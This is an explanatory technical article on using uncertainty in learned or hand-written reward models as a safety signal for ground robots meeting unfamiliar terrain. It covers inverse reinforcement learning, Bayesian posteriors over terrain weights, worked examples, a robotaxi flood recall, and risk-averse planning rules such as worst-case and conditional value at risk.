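# Uncertainty in learned reward models as a safety signal for robots in unfamiliar environments

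## What goes wrong when a robot meets terrain its reward model has never seen?

A reward model is a function that scores states of the world, or whole routes through it, by how desirable they are. Ground robots that work away from marked roads need one to choose among surfaces. A short route across a field may take more time or energy, or cause more damage, than a longer route by road, and a computer can compare the two only if each has a score. Engineers write the function themselves or have the robot learn it from a person's driving. Either way, the function reflects the terrain that people considered at the time, and the robot may well encounter terrain that nobody anticipated.

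Some researchers treat this gap as a matter of uncertainty. If the training data doesn't settle the value of a surface, a robot can in principle compute how uncertain that value is and use the result as a warning. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) describes a wheeled robot in a simulated village that has learned about asphalt and grass and then comes to mud.

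### From terrain to route

A state describes the robot's situation at one moment. For choosing a route, the state can simply be the cell of ground the robot occupies. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, consists of the states, the actions available to the robot, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward.

A reward feature is a measured property of a state on which the reward depends. Ellis and colleagues use one feature for each kind of ground, so that a muddy cell has the value 1 for mud and 0 for asphalt and grass. A reward weight is the number that fixes how good or bad one unit of a feature is. In a linear reward model, the reward of a cell is each weight times its feature, added up, and the reward of a route is the sum over its cells:

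R(route) = Σ w · φ(s), summed over every cell s on the route

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in cell s, w is the list of weights, and the dot means "multiply the matching entries and add". With features this simple, the formula gives the number of asphalt cells times the asphalt weight, plus the number of grass cells times the grass weight, and so on. The numbers of cells of each type are the route's feature counts. Ellis and colleagues chose a linear function over a neural network because they wanted the robot to learn from very few demonstrations.

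To turn the weights into motion, the robot's perception software labels each pixel of the camera image with a terrain type and builds a map of each type. Multiplying each map by its weight and adding the results gives a costmap, a grid of the surroundings in which cells with low reward have a high cost. A separate layer marks buildings, trees and other obstacles. The planner then searches for the lowest-cost path to the goal that the vehicle can physically drive, building it from short manoeuvres.

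The planner uses only the costs and has no access to the evidence behind them, so a poorly supported weight directly affects the route. Mud also doesn't block the robot the way a wall does, and in this system only the weight on mud can keep the robot from driving into it.

### Where the reward comes from

A robot can learn a reward function from demonstrations. A person drives the robot by remote control, and an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain the driving. This is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and its central difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same driving equally well. In the Ellis study, the human driver stayed almost entirely on asphalt to show a preference for roads over grass, and did so in a part of the village that had no mud. Those drives are good evidence that asphalt is preferable to grass but no evidence about mud, since a driver who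 dreaded mud and one who enjoyed it would have steered the same way. Ellis and colleagues consider such gaps common outside the simulator too, because engineers often cannot collect data exactly where the robot will operate, and bad weather or time can change the ground after they have collected it.

The other source is a reward function that a designer writes by hand. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, call this a proxy reward because it stands in for what the designer wants and may leave things out. In their example, an engineer named Alice expects her robot to meet grass lawns and dirt paths, and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. The robot then meets lava, a hazard the researchers chose for dramatic effect.

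Alice could have tested her function carefully and still missed the omission, because an otherwise identical function with a heavy penalty on lava would have produced the same behaviour in every lava-free environment she considered. The proxy reward's output doesn't show the omission either, because the function still gives the planner the number it needs for every cell. Alice's robot also has a perception problem, because its terrain classifier has never processed lava. The classifier gives lava a meaningless label, which the reward function turns into an arbitrary score. The mud case is simpler, because the simulated robot has a feature for mud and receives correct terrain labels from the simulator, but lacks a justified weight for that feature.

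Ellis and colleagues call it infeasible to capture training data for every terrain that a robot might encounter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise look for a remedy that does not require the designer to foresee and penalise every possible misbehaviour. Listing the known hazards still helps with those hazards, but it does not settle what the robot should do about the rest.

### How unseen mud comes out ahead of grass

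Maximum entropy IRL, a widely used method from 2008, assumes that the demonstrator takes better routes more often, with the probability of a route growing exponentially with its reward.

P(route | w) = exp(w · φ(route)) / Z(w)

In this formula φ(route) stands for the feature counts of the route, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all routes possible in the training environment, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Learning means finding the weights that make the demonstrated routes most probable. Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to a single weight gives a simple rule for the correction to that weight:

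correction to weight i ∝ (count of feature i in the demonstrations) − (count of feature i that the current weights predict)

In an invented example, every route in the training area is 20 cells long, and the demonstrated route covers 18 cells of asphalt and 2 of grass. All weights start at zero, which makes every route equally probable, so the algorithm predicts the average route, which here has 10 cells of each surface. The demonstration has 8 more asphalt cells and 8 fewer grass cells than predicted, so the algorithm raises the asphalt weight and lowers the grass weight. With the new weights, it predicts more asphalt and less grass, which shrinks the differences. It repeats this step until the prediction matches the demonstration.

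The demonstrated count for mud is zero. The predicted count is also zero, whatever the weights, because no route through a mud-free area can cross mud. The correction is the difference between the two counts, so it is zero in every round, and the mud weight never changes from its initial value.

The algorithm could not learn about mud because the training area had none, and further demonstrations in the same mud-free streets would not change that. If there had been mud and the driver had steered around it, the algorithm could have learned from the avoidance. It would have predicted some muddy cells in the driver's path, found none in the demonstration, and made a negative correction.

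When Ellis and colleagues trained maximum entropy IRL on their demonstrations, it produced these weights:

| Terrain | Learned weight |
|---|---|
| Asphalt | 0.567 |
| Mud (absent from training) | 0.000 |
| Grass | −0.304 |

Two routes of equal length might each include ten cells of asphalt. One also crosses five cells of grass and scores 5.67 − 1.52 = 4.15. The other crosses five cells of mud instead and scores 5.67 + 0 = 5.67. A planner that follows these weights will choose the route through mud, and in simulation the robot did drive into it.

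The effect of a terrain's weight depends on the other terrains' weights, so zero is not necessarily neutral. Grass fell below zero because the driver avoided it, and asphalt rose above zero because the driver sought it out. Mud stayed between them, although the calculation included no evidence about mud. Lowering the starting value for all terrains together would not fix this. In the invented example, the corrections to asphalt and grass cancel out, so their weights end up on either side of the common starting value, wherever it lies, and mud stays between them. An engineer could give mud alone a low starting value, but only after thinking of mud. Ellis and colleagues grant that different initial values might have kept their robot away from an unseen hazard, but add that this would not solve the general problem.

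The method also fails to distinguish indifference from missing evidence, a distinction that a cautious planner would need. If the demonstrator was indifferent to a surface, the evidence can bring its weight close to zero. Mud gets the same number in the costmap, but only because there was no evidence about it.

More flexible reward models have a similar problem. In *GIFT*, a study of robot arms that handle objects on a table, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) warn that a reward function trained on demonstrations with a paintbrush may assign arbitrary values to scenes with modelling clay, however the function is parameterised. A neural network's score for a new object may depend on how the network extrapolates, rather than on a separate weight left at its starting value of zero, and so may be harder to predict.

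Amin and colleagues also distinguish this from a case in which the robot learns the wrong rule from the right behaviour. Someone keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop to show that liquids should stay away from electronics, but the robot learns to avoid laptops. A driver who keeps to asphalt because the cargo is fragile could similarly mislead a ground robot, since the drives would fit a preference for asphalt as well as a preference for smooth ground. The two preferences would lead to different behaviour only when the robot reaches a smooth surface that is not asphalt.

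### A driverless car and a flooded road

Vehicles in service misjudge surfaces too. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo driverless taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. In a defect notice to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The floodwaters of Salado Creek in San Antonio, Texas, swept the car away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps and tightened its weather rules to keep the cars away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding.

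Waymo resumed service in San Antonio in September after software work that included floodwater detection, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). Water was still a problem in November, when several of its cars stalled in heavy rain in San Francisco. Waymo halted service there for a day and suspended it again the following week ahead of more storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

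The defect notice Waymo submitted on 6 May describes a vehicle that detected the water hazard but responded too weakly. Waymo left the "cause" field blank, so the notice is not evidence that a learned reward was to blame, or that a car with an explicitly uncertain reward would have stopped.

### Uncertainty about the reward

Mud is out of distribution (OOD) for the robot in the running example, meaning that it is unlike the data the robot learned from. A probability distribution over possible weights can represent the fact that mud is unfamiliar, which a single set of weights cannot.

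The prior is the probability distribution the engineer assigns to possible rewards before seeing the training evidence. Ellis and colleagues allow each weight four values, from −2 to 1, and an engineer with no opinion about mud might call all four equally likely. The posterior is the distribution updated on that evidence. Once the robot has processed the drives along asphalt, nearly all the probability for the asphalt weight is on one value, while the probability for the mud weight is still spread over all four.

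That spread is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and can be reduced by collecting relevant data. The spread would narrow if someone drove the robot through an area with muddy patches and steered around each one. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in outcomes that remains however much data one collects. The same robot may grip a wet grass slope on one run and slide on the next. A thousand recorded runs would show how often it slides, but not whether it will slide on the following run. A robot can have a lot of one kind of uncertainty and little of the other. The proposal for unseen terrain concerns the epistemic kind.

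A robot can keep many candidate reward functions, each with a probability, instead of committing to one. Where the candidates disagree about a piece of ground, the robot acts cautiously, for instance by planning a route around it or asking a person for help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this approach for rewards that a designer wrote, and Ellis and colleagues extended it to rewards learned from demonstrations alone.

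The candidate reward functions would include one that treats mud as harmless and one that treats it as ruinous, because the drives on asphalt rule out neither. This uncertainty is of little use unless the robot is more certain about asphalt than about mud, since otherwise it would have no reason to choose the road. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore want uncertainty to be low where the training environment tested the reward and high where it did not. They argue that the robot can only work out where it should be uncertain if it takes into account the environment for which the designer wrote the reward.

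## How does a robot work out a posterior over what terrain is worth?

The calculation rests on Bayes' theorem. The robot starts with a set of candidate reward functions, written here as lists of weights w, and a prior probability P(w) for each. For every candidate it computes the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that candidate were the true reward. It then multiplies the likelihood by the prior:

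P(w | evidence) = P(evidence | w) × P(w) / P(evidence)

The divisor P(evidence) is the same for all candidates and only makes the probabilities add up to one. The likelihood is the difficult part, because it has to describe how a person who wanted w would produce the evidence. A demonstrator picks a route and a designer picks a reward function, so the two need different likelihoods.

### Evidence from demonstrations

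Ramachandran and Amir gave IRL this form in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They illustrated the ambiguity of demonstrations with an expert who keeps returning to one state. The expert's usual action there leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two other states with probability 0.3. The expert may value the first state itself, or may value one of the other two and return to the first in order to reach it. All three explanations fit the behaviour, so they assign a probability to each.

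Their likelihood treats a demonstration as a series of choices. For a candidate reward R, let Q*(s, a) be the total reward that someone can expect after taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The probability that the expert takes action a is then

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)), summed over every action a′ available in s

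The expert is more likely to choose better actions, but may make mistakes. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the expert is trying to collect reward rather than explore, and that the expert's way of choosing actions doesn't change over time. Under these assumptions, the probability of the whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

The parameter β, which Ramachandran and Amir called α, expresses confidence in the demonstrator. At β = 0, all actions are equally probable under every candidate reward, so the posterior equals the prior. As β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1, and a single drive along asphalt becomes strong evidence against any reward that favours grass. Doubling every weight and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged, so β can be interpreted only once the researcher has fixed the scale of the weights. The researcher usually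 chooses β too, so the robot's certainty depends partly on an assumption about how reliably people choose the best action.

Ellis and colleagues instead use the maximum entropy formula for whole routes, with β added to every exponent, including those in Z(w):

P(route | w) = exp(β w · φ(route)) / Z(w)

They restrict β to values between 0 and 1 and set it to 0.3 to express fairly low confidence in the driver. With three terrains and four possible values for each weight, there are 4³ = 64 candidates, few enough to evaluate every one. The set of possible values limits what the robot can believe. Giving each terrain a different weight requires at least as many values as terrains, and a belief such as "water is ten times worse than grass" requires a wider or less evenly spaced set.

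### A worked example with three terrains

Suppose the robot knows asphalt, grass and mud, and each weight is −2, −1, 0 or 1. A uniform prior gives each of the 64 candidates a probability of 1/64. The demonstrator comes to a fork where two cells of asphalt and two cells of grass both lead to the goal, and takes the asphalt. With β = 1 and only two possible routes, the formula becomes

P(asphalt route | w) = exp(2w_asphalt) / (exp(2w_asphalt) + exp(2w_grass)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(w_asphalt − w_grass)))

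Only the difference between the two weights matters. There are 16 pairs of asphalt and grass weights, which fall into seven groups:

| Asphalt weight minus grass weight | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the demonstration | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Number of pairs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Multiplying each likelihood by its number of pairs and adding the results gives 8. Each pair occurs with four mud weights, so the total over all 64 candidates is 32. The prior is the same for every candidate and cancels out, so a candidate's posterior probability is its likelihood divided by 32. The probability of a candidate with asphalt at 1 and grass at −2 therefore rises from 0.0156 to 0.0312, whatever its mud weight. If those two values are swapped, the probability falls below 0.0001.

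The distribution for one terrain comes from adding up all candidates that share a value for it. For an asphalt weight of 1, the four possible grass weights contribute (0.998 + 0.982 + 0.881 + 0.500) / 8 = 0.420. The same sum for every other value gives the following posterior:

| Terrain | P(−2) | P(−1) | P(0) | P(1) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 0.080 | 0.190 | 0.310 | 0.420 | 0.07 |
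| Grass | 0.420 | 0.310 | 0.190 | 0.080 | −1.07 |
| Mud | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.50 |

The mean for asphalt, for example, is 1 × 0.420 − 1 × 0.190 − 2 × 0.080 = 0.07. Mud still has its prior distribution.

More demonstrations at the same fork do not change that. After n of them, the likelihood is the single-demonstration likelihood raised to the power n, and the mud weight still does not appear in it. For each of the four mud values, adding up the 16 asphalt and grass pairs gives the same number S. The posterior probability of any one mud value is then S / (S + S + S + S) = 1/4. The next table gives the mean of each weight with its standard deviation, a measure of spread, in brackets:

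| Demonstrations | Asphalt | Grass | Mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 (1.12) | −0.50 (1.12) | −0.50 (1.12) |
| 1 | 0.07 (0.96) | −1.07 (0.96) | −0.50 (1.12) |
| 10 | 0.52 (0.64) | −1.52 (0.64) | −0.50 (1.12) |
| 100 | 0.85 (0.35) | −1.85 (0.35) | −0.50 (1.12) |

After one demonstration, the robot is only slightly more certain about asphalt than about mud. After a hundred, the posterior spread for mud is about three times that for asphalt. A cautious planner needs this contrast between tested and untested terrain.

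The means alone would not keep the robot out of the mud. They rank mud between asphalt and grass, as ordinary maximum entropy IRL did, and the gap between mud and grass widens as evidence against grass accumulates. Ramachandran and Amir proved that planning with the mean reward gives the smallest expected loss, but in this example it would send the robot through mud to avoid grass. Choi and Kim (2011) instead use the single most probable reward function. Here four candidates tie for most probable, one for each mud value, so a program would have to choose among them arbitrarily. Both methods discard the spread of the posterior, which is what could warn the robot about mud.

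### What the prior contributes

Since the posterior for mud is the same as the prior, the engineer's choice of prior determines how unsure the robot will be about unseen terrain. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for someone with no opinion, and a prior that peaks at zero for the many problems in which most states have little or no reward. A sharp peak at zero would be a poor choice for unfamiliar ground, because the robot would start out fairly confident that mud is harmless, and driving on asphalt would not correct that belief.

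The example also assumed that the terrains' values are independent in the prior. An engineer might instead believe that soft natural surfaces tend to have similar values, in which case evidence about grass would also shift the distribution for mud. Ramachandran and Amir tried a prior like this in simulated adventure games, where neighbouring states tend to have related rewards, and it did significantly better than priors without that structure. Such a prior helps only if the terrains it links really do have similar values. A robot that lowers its estimate for mud because people avoid grass may happen to be right. But if its prior links ice to asphalt because both are smooth, evidence about asphalt would make it confident about ice for a bad reason.

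Ellis and colleagues show how much a prior can affect a robot's uncertainty, which they measure with normalised entropy. This is 0 when one value has all the probability and 1 when all values are equally likely. With a nearly uniform prior, the entropy was practically 0 for asphalt, 0.974 for grass and 0.981 for mud. With an informative prior, which encodes a preference among the terrains, it was 0.759 for grass and 0.797 for mud, so the robot was more certain about mud even though it had not seen any.

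Even under the nearly uniform prior, the mean for mud was −0.687 rather than −0.5. A rule in the prior probably explains the shift. Ellis and colleagues exclude every candidate whose weights are all equal, because any driving is equally good under such a reward. Once the evidence has fixed asphalt's weight at 1, the rule removes the candidate in which grass and mud are also 1, which makes a mud weight of 1 less likely. A distribution with probability 0.157 on that value and 0.281 on each of the others reproduces both the mean and the entropy they report for mud.

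Their figures for grass are harder to explain. The entropies for grass and mud are almost the same, although the driver could avoid grass and mostly did. The mean for grass also rose, to −0.258, whereas in the worked example it fell. One possible reason is that Z(w) was left out of the calculation. The driver did cross a little grass, and without Z(w) each cell crossed raises the estimated worth of that surface, even if other routes would have crossed many more. Ellis and colleagues give the likelihood only up to a constant of proportionality, so the article does not show whether they left Z(w) out.

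### Evidence from a written reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a posterior from a proxy reward, a problem they call inverse reward design (IRD). Their central assumption is that designers are more likely to write proxies that lead to truly good behaviour in the training environment. Alice, the engineer in their example, may have chosen strange reward values, but she presumably checked that the robot drove sensibly on grass and dirt.

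To evaluate a candidate for the true reward, the robot first plans in the training environment with Alice's proxy and records the average feature counts of the resulting routes, φ̃. It then scores this driving with the candidate's weights. The likelihood grows exponentially with the score:

P(proxy | w, training environment) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z̃(w)

In this formula, β represents how good Alice is at designing rewards. Z̃(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the proxies she could have written, using the feature counts each would produce.

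The training environment had no lava, so the lava count is zero for every possible proxy. With independent priors, the posterior for the lava weight therefore equals its prior. This holds even if Alice's function contains an explicit number for lava, because that number had no effect on the driving.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The conclusion depends on what else the speaker could have said. Similarly, IRD uses Z̃(w) to measure how well Alice's alternatives would have done if w were the true reward.

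Without the comparison, a candidate that gives a high score to all driving would seem to explain whatever Alice wrote very well. Raising the asphalt and grass weights by the same amount increases the score of both routes at the fork, but it also increases Z̃(w) by the same factor, so the likelihood doesn't change.

The fork can also serve as Alice's training environment. Suppose she writes a proxy that prefers asphalt, choosing from the same 64 sets of weights, and the robot always takes the better route and picks at random in a tie. Of the 64 possible proxies, 24 send the robot over asphalt, 24 send it over grass and 16 are ties. With β = 1 the likelihood of her proxy is

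exp(2w_asphalt) / (24 exp(2w_asphalt) + 24 exp(2w_grass) + 16 exp(w_asphalt + w_grass))

The posterior means are 0.11 for asphalt, −1.11 for grass and −0.50 for mud, very close to the result of one demonstration. All 24 proxies that favour asphalt lead to the same posterior, whatever their value for mud.

### Why the normaliser is expensive

The example has only 64 proxies, and it is easy to see which route scores highest under each. In a realistic environment, the computer has to solve a planning problem to find out how a robot would drive under a given proxy, and calculating Z̃(w) means doing this for every proxy that Alice might have written. If the weights can take any value, there are infinitely many such proxies. Z̃(w) also can't be ignored as P(evidence) can, because it differs between candidates. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues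 offer two ways around the problem.

One way to approximate the full sum is to sample. The computer draws a limited number of proxies, plans with each in the training environment and adds up their exponentials. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that including the candidate w itself among the samples helped. A sampled proxy's feature counts do not depend on the candidate being evaluated, so the computer can plan once per sample and reuse the result.

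The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over routes. The likelihood then has the form of maximum entropy IRL, and β, which sets how much the robot trusts Alice, acts as a number of demonstrations. The robot works out how it would drive in the training environment under Alice's proxy, treats the resulting feature counts as if they came from β demonstrations, and runs IRL on them. At the fork, this gives exactly the posteriors in the table of repeated demonstrations, with β = 10 matching the row for ten demonstrations and β = 100 the row for a hundred. Mud keeps its prior distribution in every row, so the approximation preserves the robot's uncertainty about mud, which is the property that matters for safety. It also shows that a written reward adds little information beyond the behaviour it produces in training.

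A designer can supply more evidence by writing several proxies. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward function for each training environment. They assume that each proxy depends only on the true reward and its own environment, which allows them to multiply the likelihoods:

P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(proxy 1 | w, environment 1) × … × P(proxy N | w, environment N) × P(w)

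For terrain, a designer could write one reward for a map with asphalt and grass and another for a map with grass and mud, without making the two sets of numbers agree. Each proxy would narrow the posterior for the surfaces on its own map, and a surface on neither map would keep its prior. Ratner and colleagues asked people to design rewards for a grid-world navigation task and for a robot arm moving around a person and fragile objects. Designing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than designing one reward for all of them. In new test environments, the gap between the true reward earned and the best possible was also 69.8% smaller. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, which is usually the case for terrain.

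### From 64 candidates to larger problems

Evaluating every candidate soon becomes impractical. Ten terrains with four possible values each give 4¹⁰ candidates, more than a million. A reward function that works directly on camera images has far more adjustable numbers. Researchers therefore approximate the posterior.

Ramachandran and Amir used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that draw samples from a distribution without computing all of it. The computer starts with a random reward function and proposes a small change. If the changed function has a higher posterior probability, the computer adopts it. If the probability is lower, the computer adopts it only some of the time, depending on the ratio between the two probabilities. P(evidence) cancels out of this ratio. Over many steps, the computer visits each region of reward functions roughly in proportion to that region's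 posterior probability. In the three-terrain example, a proposal that changes only the mud weight always has a ratio of 1, so the computer always accepts it and the samples spread over all mud values.

Each proposal still requires the Q* values for a new reward function, which means solving another planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir reduced this computation with an algorithm called PolicyWalk, which stores the best behaviour for the current reward function and checks whether it is still the best after a small change to that function. Usually it is, or it needs only a small correction. They tested PolicyWalk on randomly generated decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, and it recovered the true rewards substantially better than an earlier IRL algorithm that returns a single answer. In a problem with 16 states, the samples also lay close to the true distribution of rewards.

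For tasks with images as input, even one planning problem can be too much. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, estimated that a single sample from standard Bayesian IRL would take more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor for an Atari video game. Their method, Bayesian reward extrapolation, uses a different kind of evidence. A person or a program compares pairs of recorded demonstrations, and the likelihood that route j is preferable to route i is

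P(j preferred to i | R) = exp(β R(j)) / (exp(β R(i)) + exp(β R(j)))

This is the formula from the fork, where the demonstrator in effect preferred one of two routes. Both routes are already recorded, so the computer only has to score them, not plan new ones. Brown and colleagues also sped up the scoring. They first trained a neural network to summarise each image as 64 numbers, then froze it and used those numbers as features in a linear reward model. The computer adds up the features of each demonstration once, and scoring each new candidate reward function then takes only a few multiplications. With 66 comparisons among 12 demonstrations, a laptop drew 100,000 samples from the posterior in about five minutes.

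On five Atari games, programs trained on the resulting rewards scored higher on average than the best demonstration. In small grid worlds, standard Bayesian IRL did significantly better than the comparison method when there were more than five optimal demonstrations, while the comparison method did better when the demonstrations were imperfect but ranked.

In Breakout, one of the games, the posterior was wide for play beyond the training data. The player knocks out layers of bricks with a ball, and the best demonstration scored only 32 points. Brown and colleagues trained a program on the most probable reward, and it averaged 401 points by reaching bricks that no demonstration had reached. The posterior mean for its play was high, at 98, but the fifth percentile was −370 because the demonstrations left open the possibility that hitting the upper bricks was bad. The researchers then added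 two ranked examples, one from this program and one from a program that never released the ball, which raised the fifth percentile for the skilled program to 289.

The shortcut can make the robot overconfident on unfamiliar terrain, because the posterior covers only the weights on the 64 frozen features and leaves out uncertainty about the features themselves. If the network maps mud to nearly the same numbers as asphalt, the robot will be as confident about mud as it is about asphalt, however many samples it draws.

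### Inferring values before rewards

A more recent line of work keeps ordinary demonstrations as evidence and avoids repeated planning by reversing the order of inference. Getting from a reward function to Q* requires planning, but getting from Q* to the reward takes one step:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best Q* in the next state)

The reward for a move is its total value, Q*, minus γ times the value of the following state, where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a sampler called ValueWalk, which draws Q* values first and computes the rewards from them. ValueWalk is still an MCMC method, and such methods become slow when there are many quantities to infer.

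*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combines the same reversal with variational inference. Variational inference assumes a simple shape for the posterior and adjusts its parameters until it fits, instead of drawing samples. The paper's method, QVIRL, uses a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for Q*, along with numbers that determine how strongly different Q* values vary together. The one-step formula turns these into a distribution over rewards. Training makes the demonstrated actions more probable and penalises the network when the reward distribution moves away from the prior. QVIRL approximates the steps that have no exact solution, such as finding the distribution of the highest of several uncertain values.

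Bajgar and colleagues checked the approximation on 100 random grid worlds of 8 × 8 cells, with five short demonstrations in each. They measured how often a cell's true reward fell inside the range to which the posterior gave 90% probability. For a well-calibrated method, this should happen about 90% of the time. The range contained the true reward for 90.1% of cells with QVIRL and 88.8% with ValueWalk, but only 52.1% with AVRIL, an earlier variational method from 2021. AVRIL is far too confident because it keeps a single estimate of Q*, while the other two keep a distribution. For a robot that relies on uncertainty as a warning, such overconfidence is worse than slow computation, because the robot would receive a narrow range and have no sign that it was wrong.

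The other tests were a simulated lunar lander, a simulated highway, and the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, where QVIRL learned from raw pixels. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, against 20.0 and 740 for a strong imitation method that produces no posterior. These results show that Bayesian IRL can now handle image input, but they leave open whether its uncertainty is accurate there, because Bajgar and colleagues could check the posterior against a reliable reference only in the small grid worlds. None of the tests involved a robot on natural terrain.

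Moving to a neural network also removes the 64-candidate calculation's guarantee that mud keeps its prior distribution. In QVIRL's version for continuous states, the penalty that holds rewards near the prior applies only to states in the training data, and the researcher must choose how heavily to weight it against the demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding auxiliary data from places the expert did not visit, such as recordings of the learner's own attempts. For a field robot, these could be drives through mud that nobody has judged good or bad. They would train the network to remain unsure about mud, but someone would first have to take the robot to a muddy place or find recordings of one. For terrain missing from both the demonstrations and the auxiliary data, the width of the posterior depends on how the network extrapolates.

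## How does the posterior become cautious behaviour?

A planner needs a single score for each route, but a posterior supplies one for every candidate reward function. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply each score by the candidate's probability and add up the results, which gives the expected reward. With a linear reward model,

E[reward of route] = E[w · φ(route)] = E[w] · φ(route)

The feature counts φ(route) are the same under every candidate, so averaging the reward over the candidates only replaces the weights with their means. A planner that maximises expected reward therefore takes the same route it would take if it knew only the mean weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that this ignores the uncertainty they computed. The same problem arises with a nonlinear reward model, because the average of several reward functions is itself a reward function. The spread would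 matter only if the robot could learn more about the reward along the way.

After one demonstration, the mean weights in the three-terrain example are −1.07 for grass and −0.50 for mud. Ten cells of mud score −5.0, so a robot planning with these means will choose grass instead only if the grass route is at most four cells long. It would make the same choice if someone had measured the mud weight at exactly −0.50. For the posterior's spread to affect the route, the planner has to give bad possibilities more influence than their probability alone would.

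### Planning for the worst sampled reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of weights w₁, …, w_N from the posterior and look for the route that does best under whichever of them is least favourable to it:

best route = argmax over routes of [ min over i of w_i · φ(route) ]

The planner can also take the minimum separately at each step:

best route = argmax over routes of [ Σ over cells s of ( min over i of w_i · φ(s) ) ]

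Taking the minimum at each step is stricter, because the least favourable sample can change from one cell to the next. Suppose the robot knows grass but has seen neither mud nor snow, and the posterior has produced two samples:

| | Mud | Snow | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Sample 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

In this example, two reward functions sampled from the posterior both score grass as −1 per cell. One scores mud as −2 and snow as +1, and the other swaps those two scores. One route crosses five cells of mud and five of snow, and another crosses ten cells of grass. Under either sample, the mud and snow route scores −10 + 5 = −5 and the grass route scores −10, so a planner that compares worst-case scores for whole routes chooses mud and snow. A planner that takes the worst score at each step counts both mud and snow as −2, which gives that route a total of −20, so it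 chooses grass. It combines the mud penalty from one sample with the snow penalty from the other, although neither sample penalises both.

The stricter rule is easier to compute because the minimum for each cell is a fixed number that can go into an ordinary costmap. The worst case for a whole route is not a sum over cells, so the usual planning methods don't work, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest linear programming instead.

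They compared the two versions before their main experiment, in grid worlds where the robot meets lava that the designer had not considered. The step-by-step minimum was substantially more robust, probably because the number of samples was limited. A whole-route minimum guards against two bad terrains only if a single sample has the worst value for both. If mud and snow each have an independent one-in-four chance of being −2, there is a 48% chance that at least one of ten samples has both at −2. The step-by-step minimum can take the two values from different samples, which raises the chance to 89%.

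Both versions take a minimum, which ignores probability, so one very unlikely sample counts as much as a likely one. Drawing more samples makes this worse because an unlikely one is more likely to be included. After one demonstration at the fork, all 64 candidates still have some probability, including the one that sets every weight to −2. With enough samples, the worst case is therefore −2 for asphalt, grass and mud alike. The robot then has no reason to prefer any surface and takes the shortest route, even if it crosses mud.

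Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, also object that worst-case planning is often too cautious. They argue that a driverless car should treat a strange object on the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner need not do the same with a strange pattern on the floor. They wanted a rule with an adjustable degree of caution.

### Averaging over the worst cases

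Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. If that fraction is 100%, CVaR is the mean, and as the fraction shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst case. A percentile, by contrast, marks only where the tail begins, not how bad the outcomes within it are. If one terrain has a 6% chance of being worth −2 and another has a 6% chance of being worth −200, the fifth percentile is −2 for the first and −200 for the second. But if the chance is 4% in both cases, the fifth percentile does not reflect either loss.

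A posterior with few possible values needs some care, because the edge of the worst half can fall in the middle of one value. For asphalt, the values −2 and −1 have a total probability of 0.27, so 0.23 of the 0.31 on the value 0 also belongs to the worst half. The average is (−2 × 0.080 − 1 × 0.190 + 0 × 0.230) / 0.5 = −0.70. Averaging over all values up to and including 0 would give −0.60, which is too optimistic. Brown and colleagues use a formula that handles this automatically. For a worst fraction q and an uncertain outcome X,

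CVaR = max over σ of [ σ − (1/q) × E[ max(0, σ − X) ] ]

The expectation is the average amount by which outcomes fall short of σ, and the σ that maximises the formula lies at the edge of the tail. For asphalt that is σ = 0, and the formula gives 0 − 2 × (0.080 × 2 + 0.190 × 1) = −0.70 again. Because the formula is itself a maximisation, one linear program can find the best route and σ together.

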